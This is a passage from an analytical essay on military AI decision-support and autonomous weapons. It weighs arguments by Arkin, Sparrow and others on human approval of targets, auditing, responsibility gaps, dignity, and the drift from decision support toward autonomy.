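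An audit after the fact would avoid that conflict. Suppose that the Pentagon recorded who approved each target, and that an auditor with the right clearance checked records at random:

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

where v is the share of attacks without human approval and n is the number of records the auditor checks. If 1 attack in 100 lacked approval, 300 records would reveal at least one case about 95 per cent of the time. If it were 1 in 1,000, the same audit would succeed only about 26 per cent of the time, and it would take about 3,000 records to reach 95 per cent.

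The auditor could be an inspector general or a congressional investigator, who has no power to switch anything off during a battle. But if the record showed only a name and a time, an approval given after two seconds would pass as compliance. To detect approvals given without real review, the auditor would also need to know how long the officer had the case open and which sources he consulted. Congress could order the Pentagon to keep such records without waiting for a treaty or giving any company a say over operations.

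## The arguments for stopping at decision support

People who want armed forces to adopt decision support but not lethal autonomous weapons think an officer's approval of each target is worth having. Nadibaidze reports that Frank Whitworth, whose agency then ran Maven, called the system a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl made a legal argument for this position on the ICRC's blog in 2024. According to Dorsey's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), they think software can provide valuable input on whether a target is lawful but should never replace human judgement. Anthropic took a similar position in its dispute with the Pentagon, but only for current models.

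Their reasons can be combined into one argument with four premises:

1. Overload causes deadly errors, and software can relieve it.
2. Machines sort large amounts of data well but judge context badly.
3. We can hold a person responsible for deciding to kill.
4. If a machine's error has to pass through a person, that person can catch it.

Overload is the reason to adopt the software. Context, responsibility and the chance to catch errors are the reasons to go no further.

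### Testing the premises

Overloaded people miss things, and software that merges reports can reduce their workload, though researchers have seldom measured by how much. But the best-documented mistakes also had other causes. The Predator crew over Uruzgan knew about the children, and an analyst had noticed the changes at Minab.

A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst blames his superiors for the state of the records on Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, summarize what he said in a Sky documentary. He said the rules required analysts to recheck each developed target every three to five years, but records went much longer without review, and the agency's leaders considered this acceptable. This is one man's allegation, but the work does not sound beyond human capacity. If there were 200,000 records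 on Iran and each needed an hour's attention every four years, 30 full-time analysts could do it. At four hours each, 120 could. If he is right, the overload came partly from a decision about where to assign people, and faster software made the consequences of that decision worse.

The premise about context is easier to support. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives examples of context that a weapon would have to take into account. In some countries men carry guns as a matter of honour, and an old tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he adds that whether an attack is proportionate depends on what else the commander could do and what would happen if he waited. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2016, but a clearer image of a man with a rifle does not show why he is carrying it.

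However, the officer may not know either. If he sees the same video and database entry as the software, his advantage is that he can call someone who knows the village, which is mostly theoretical if he has no time to call. Sorting also involves judgements about context, and whoever counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in Lavender's training data had already made a bad one.

Dorsey also worries that numbers replace the judgement that decision support is supposed to leave to people. Armies were already using the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. An officer can easily start treating every strike below that number as acceptable. Dorsey thinks AI extends this habit, and *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) makes the same case at greater length. A person who only compares the software's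 estimate with a limit is formally making a proportionality decision but isn't using judgement.

The third premise is true as a matter of law, but the possibility of being held responsible deters carelessness only if people sometimes are, and there are few examples of that. McChrystal punished six officers after Uruzgan, but nobody was disciplined in the Hornet case, and the Pentagon has not published its report on Minab.

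The experiments on human review suggest that people can catch errors when they have time and evidence of their own. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, describe blame as a further obstacle, a point they borrow from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An operator who overrides a machine takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts bad advice can point to the machine. The table extends their point to all four outcomes.

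| | The recommendation was right | The recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approves | The strike succeeds | The officer can blame the software |
| Officer rejects | The officer let an enemy escape | Usually nobody finds out |

An officer who correctly rejects a target may have saved a family, but the rejection has no visible result that anyone could praise. Planting buildings known to be harmless among the nominated targets would help here too, because commanders could then see correct rejections and reward them.

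The premises about context and catching errors also depend on how well machines and people currently do these tasks. If software came to judge context better than officers, and officers caught few of its remaining mistakes, both considerations would favor removing the officer.

### The military case for autonomy

Armed forces have good reasons to want weapons that can attack without human approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the possibility of losing communications the strongest reason, although it wants Congress to restrict such weapons.

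Remote control has other problems besides jamming. Sparrow, who also opposes these weapons, points out that long-range drones send huge amounts of data through satellites, which limits how many can fly at once. In a war between major powers, those satellites would be early targets. A submarine risks detection if it keeps communicating with a distant operator. Optical fibre can protect the link to a small drone a few kilometres away, but it doesn't help long-range drones or submarines.

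The argument's weakness is that losing the link also prevents anyone from calling off an attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore concludes that the cases for and against full autonomy rest on the same facts. Being unable to call off an attack is less of a problem for a submarine hunting warships in the open ocean than for a drone looking for trucks near a town.

Speed is another reason given for letting machines decide. Sparrow thinks that air combat may come to require decisions faster than the human nervous system can make them. Crews facing ballistic missiles already have this problem. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time that is naturally short and time that commanders have made short. A missile crew has only as long as the missile takes to arrive. In Gaza, by contrast, officers said their superiors pressed them to approve targets as fast as the software produced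 them. The speed argument is strong in the first situation and very weak in the second, because a commander who can relax the deadline does not need a machine to meet it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes the legal point that a force cannot excuse poor precautions by deliberately leaving itself too little time.

Even when the enemy sets the deadline, a faster machine may not leave people more time. Amoroso and colleagues consider nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between launch and impact. Suppose that software detects a launch 4 minutes sooner, but officers need 6 extra minutes to check that the alarm is genuine. They then have 2 minutes less to decide. They could skip the check, but a false alarm might then start a nuclear war. In conventional missile defence, a false alarm usually wastes an interceptor,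 though it sometimes kills a pilot, so the balance between speed and checking is different.

Finally, a small drone's pilot often works near the front, where the enemy hunts for him. If the weapon could find its own target, he could launch it and leave, or never go there. A government that rejects such a weapon may lose some of its own soldiers to keep a person in the decision, and opponents of autonomy tend to give this too little weight. But if the weapon makes mistakes in a populated area, the risk moves from the pilot to civilians, who did not agree to it.

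### A machine without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous weapons might eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do. He thinks that fear, exhaustion and the wish for revenge lead soldiers to kill civilians, and that it is unrealistic to expect them to obey the law strictly under such stress. In Arkin (2015), he writes that he does not favour lethal weapons of any kind, but that the present level of civilian death is unacceptable.

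A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure. Consider soldiers at a checkpoint where 1,000 drivers fail to slow down, of whom 10 are carrying bombs. The soldiers have to fire before the cars reach them, and they shoot at 60, including all 10 bombers and 50 frightened or inattentive people. A robot could let every car come right up to it. The army would lose at most 10 robots, and the 50 other drivers would survive. (The figures are invented, but soldiers at real checkpoints face this choice.)

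Arkin adds that robots will have better sensors, combine information faster and feel no anger. They could also report crimes they observed, and their presence might make human soldiers behave better. Arkin concludes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if such machines came to obey the law better than soldiers, using them might be morally required.

His argument is serious and carefully limited. He expects progress to be slow and wants such weapons only for narrow missions, such as fighting snipers or guarding a perimeter in the Korean Demilitarized Zone. He would use them alongside soldiers in wars between states, not against insurgents who live among civilians. He supports a moratorium until researchers know whether the weapons can meet his standard, but considers a ban premature.

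The checkpoint example supports him less than it first seems to. A remotely controlled robot could wait just as long before firing, because its operator is not in the car's path either. The benefit comes from taking soldiers out of danger, and they can still decide when to fire. People out of danger can still be afraid, as the Predator crew in Nevada were for the soldiers on the ground. An autonomous weapon guarding those soldiers would need a rule for how much risk to them to accept, and a commander would have to set it.

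A machine feels no anger, but angry people can choose its settings, as the accounts of Lavender's cut-offs suggest. Software applies those settings automatically, whereas some soldiers refuse cruel orders. Arkin lists the military's reluctance to let robots refuse orders among the objections to his proposal.

He also uses the Vincennes as an example of people distorting evidence to fit what they expect, which robots need not do. A machine reading the altitude data would have detected that the airliner was climbing, but it might have fired anyway if it followed the ship's rule of treating unknown aircraft as assumed enemies. Patriot's software also mistook the Tornado for a threat.

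Sparrow accepts that narrow missions would make lawful targets much easier to recognize, and that none of the usual doubts about recognition rule out autonomous weapons in every role. His main objection is to Arkin's standard, which a machine meets if it kills fewer civilians than the average soldier. Sparrow thinks this standard relies on judging actions mainly by their results. Someone who rejects that way of judging could say that it is wrong to attack a person without adequate reason to consider them a combatant, however many worse attacks other people would have made.

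Some of the benefits Arkin describes don't require a machine that can start an attack. He suggests software that advises soldiers on the ethics of what they are about to do, and weapons that decide when not to fire. A missile could turn away if its camera showed children where the planners had expected an empty yard. It would act without permission, but only to call off an attack that a person had ordered. The four premises give no reason to forbid this. A mistaken refusal could still endanger the troops who needed the strike, so commanders would want to know how often such mistakes happened.

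### Who is responsible for the death?

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if Arkin were right about performance. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. This would be a war crime if a person did it, and Sparrow asks whom we could fairly punish when an AI does it.

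The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns can do things they could neither predict nor control. The commander who sent the aircraft is responsible in the way an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair as the machine's choices depend less on the commander's orders. The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense, because it cannot suffer.

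Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can take responsibility for each death. In his view, enemies and their relatives are owed at least that much, including an explanation of why the person died. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices that their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. If no one can take responsibility for a death, a problem known as the responsibility gap, using the weapon wrongs either the victims or an officer who is punished for something he could not control.

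The argument depends heavily on how independent the machine is. Sparrow says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and that the responsibility gap opens as machines begin to act on reasons of their own. A drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank does not have reasons in that sense. Arkin replies that weapons are not moral agents, so a human must always bear responsibility for their use. Robillard goes further in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. He sums up his view as "no killer robots, just us" in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017).

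Others propose that a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. That would give a court someone to punish and might make the officer more careful about using the weapon. But the officer could not tell the family of someone it killed why it selected that person as a target, and Sparrow thinks that explanation is part of what the family is owed.

Sparrow noticed in 2007 that decision support has a version of the same problem. He described a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons for friends and enemies. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, it is hard to blame him, since he had no other way to identify the target. An officer who approves names from a list of scores is in a worse position than the pilot if he had the time and records to check them but his superiors discouraged him from doing so.

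Responsibility is easier to trace in the officer's case. He could have refused, and if he lacked the information to make a sound decision, somebody had decided how many targets he had to review and what he could see. A court can examine that ordinary decision about staff and deadlines for negligence or recklessness. Decision support therefore need not produce Sparrow's responsibility gap, but it does spread responsibility among people whose names may not appear on the approval.

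Woodcock and Dorsey fear that the law could also become more lenient. Its test is what a reasonable commander would have done and should have known. If every headquarters approves targets within minutes, that pace may start to seem reasonable, and more civilian deaths would count as honest mistakes. A court can resist this by asking whether the pace itself was reasonable.

### Dying by a machine's choice

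The argument from dignity concerns the person who dies. Sparrow's 2016 version builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even hostile treatment must be a response to the other person as a person. A soldier who shoots an enemy has at least recognized a human being and seen something about him that makes him a target. Sparrow argues that when a machine selects and kills the enemy, nobody has shown him that minimal respect.

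Sparrow acknowledges a weakness in his argument, which is that its strongest form requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the robot is only a means by which its commander kills, then whether its use is disrespectful depends on convention, meaning what people take such a death to express. He thinks such conventions matter enough to justify a ban, but admits that they are a weaker foundation than some critics have claimed.

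If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, much of modern war already violates it, because bomber crews may never see the people they kill and artillery shells can't identify whom they hit. Opponents of autonomous weapons could accept that conclusion, or they could argue that choosing a person to kill is worse than failing to see him. They would then object to a machine that searches for people because, unlike a shell, it selects its victims. That distinction is plausible, though it may matter little to the people killed.

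The dignity argument applies fully to some uses of decision support. Nadibaidze quotes political scientist Charli Carpenter, who worries less about machines replacing people than about "transforming human operators themselves into 'killer robots'". If software scored a man by his phone records and an officer spent 20 seconds confirming that he was male, nobody considered him as an individual in any sense Nagel would recognize. By the same reasoning, an officer who watches one vehicle for ten minutes before ordering a strike has given its occupants some consideration, even if software found the vehicle.

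An automatic defence against a missile with nobody aboard cannot offend anyone's dignity. Under the dignity argument, it therefore matters more whether a weapon attacks people or objects than whether a person formally gave permission.

### Why critics distrust the middle position

Several researchers think that decision support has benefited from the comparison with autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo challenge what they call its "perceived benignity". Dorsey explains that because a person checks every target, people assume that software errors are not critical, and regulators concentrate on weapons with no such check. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), by Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, reviews the development of these tools and the debates about them. Their research group at the University of Southern Denmark wants more attention to how people and software work together. The critics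 are probably right that its safer reputation has helped decision support avoid specific rules.

Woodcock and Dorsey's second objection is that decision support speeds up killing. They defend friction, the delays and disagreements that give people a chance to doubt, such as the hours staffs once spent preparing target lists by hand. They cite reports of about 5,000 attacks in 96 hours during recent operations, with xAI's language model Grok generating 2,000 of the targets. If this refers to Iran, it is hard to reconcile with Central Command's total of about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, which would leave only about 1,000 for the other nine. The reports may count something other than targets.

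A faster pace of attack can lead to more mistakes in total even if the software lowers the error rate. If a staff attacks 1,000 targets and 6 per cent are wrong, it makes 60 mistaken attacks. With better software it might get only 3 per cent wrong but attack 4,000 targets, which makes 120. The extra attacks could in principle save lives overall by ending the war sooner, but the campaign in Iran is not an encouraging example.

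The critics also say that the person who approves a strike may take the blame for choices that others made. This can happen even if officers can also blame the software. Inside a headquarters, saying "the system recommended it" may protect an officer's career. In public, the government can answer that a human made the final decision, and the investigation may stop at the officer whose name is on the record without reaching the commander who set the pace.

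Defenders reply that the critics treat very different tools as one thing. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that objections to one type of military AI don't automatically apply to another, and they separate software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. The distinction is sound because a program that finds disguised digging in satellite photographs does not raise the same problems as one that rates the members of a population. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* adds that support systems can help with almost any repeated decision that involves large amounts of varied data. A blanket objection to decision support would therefore also cover logistics software, such as programs that direct fuel to depots.

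An article in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, defends Israel's practice on the ground that AI is confined to the early, intelligence-gathering stage, after which staff corroborate the information and legal advisers review the attack. This procedure is sensible, but it protects people only if staff follow it, and officers have told reporters that units sometimes skipped the corroboration. Even when staff do follow it, the early stage, where AI is used, determines which people's cases reach the lawyers.

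Dorsey accepts that decision support tools can improve awareness and may help armies protect civilians, and Nadibaidze does not consider them inherently unlawful. The remaining disagreement is about what to expect in practice. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* notes that the promise of fewer errors and less civilian harm is hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza. Defenders can fairly ask how staffs without the software would have performed under the same orders. Woodcock and Dorsey object to comparing AI with error-prone humans, because the two produce results together. Comparing the same staff with and without the software is more informative, and the comparison has to count the extra attacks as well as the errors in each.

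### From support to autonomy

Armies that stop at decision support may later move to autonomous weapons. Each time an analyst accepts or rejects a target, the software's owner gains a labelled example that could train a weapon to choose targets. Linking headquarters to guns and aircraft so that nobody has to retype coordinates also builds much of the connection that an automatic attack would need. And an officer who has approved thousands of recommendations may find it hard to say what his approval adds.

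The approval record can make the software look more accurate than it is, because officers may approve recommendations without checking them. If they approved 990 of the last 1,000 recommendations, a general might wrongly conclude that the software is 99 per cent accurate and no longer needs them. Independent analysts would have to find out how many of the 990 were correct before anyone used the record as evidence for autonomy.

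Sparrow predicted this pressure in 2007. He saw a tension in building weapons for their autonomy and then not using that autonomy, and wrote that once one country fields weapons that need no supervision, others will have a strong incentive to follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a more bureaucratic pressure, in which programmes gain supporters, units come to depend on the equipment, and rules become harder to add afterwards.

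The move can be reversed, though. The Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire in 2003, but only after two friendly-fire incidents.

Decision support could also lead to AI commanding human soldiers. Sparrow and Henschke expect that future human-machine teams will often be "minotaurs", humans under the control or command of an AI. The reason, according to Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future*, is that AI is better at the thinking war requires than robots are at replacing the human body. Software might choose the targets, plan the route and tell a soldier when to fire. Because the soldier would still pull the trigger, this would satisfy a rule that only humans may kill. To prevent this, a policy of stopping at decision support would need to limit recommendations as well as weapons.

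Several barriers could slow the drift from decision support to autonomous weapons. Engineers can leave out any connection that would let targeting software fire a weapon, and require a physical action by a person instead. The software can still send coordinates automatically, which spares people from copying them, as long as the firing circuit stays separate. A government could also forbid using approval records to train weapons, while keeping the records for auditors. This ban would be hard to enforce because the same data also improves the software that advises analysts.

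Amoroso and colleagues want to extend the requirement of meaningful human control from autonomous weapons to decision support. Users would have to be able to judge whether the software's conclusions are true, form a considered opinion of its advice, foresee the likely effects of following it, and reject the advice. They propose interfaces that slow people down before the gravest decisions, a clear assignment of responsibility at each stage, and training that teaches people to be sceptical of the software as well as how to use it.

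They would prefer to put this in a treaty but doubt that governments will agree to one soon, so their second choice is national doctrine and military manuals. An army can adopt or abandon these immediately, and it would be most tempted to abandon them in a war against an enemy whose weapons fire without human approval.
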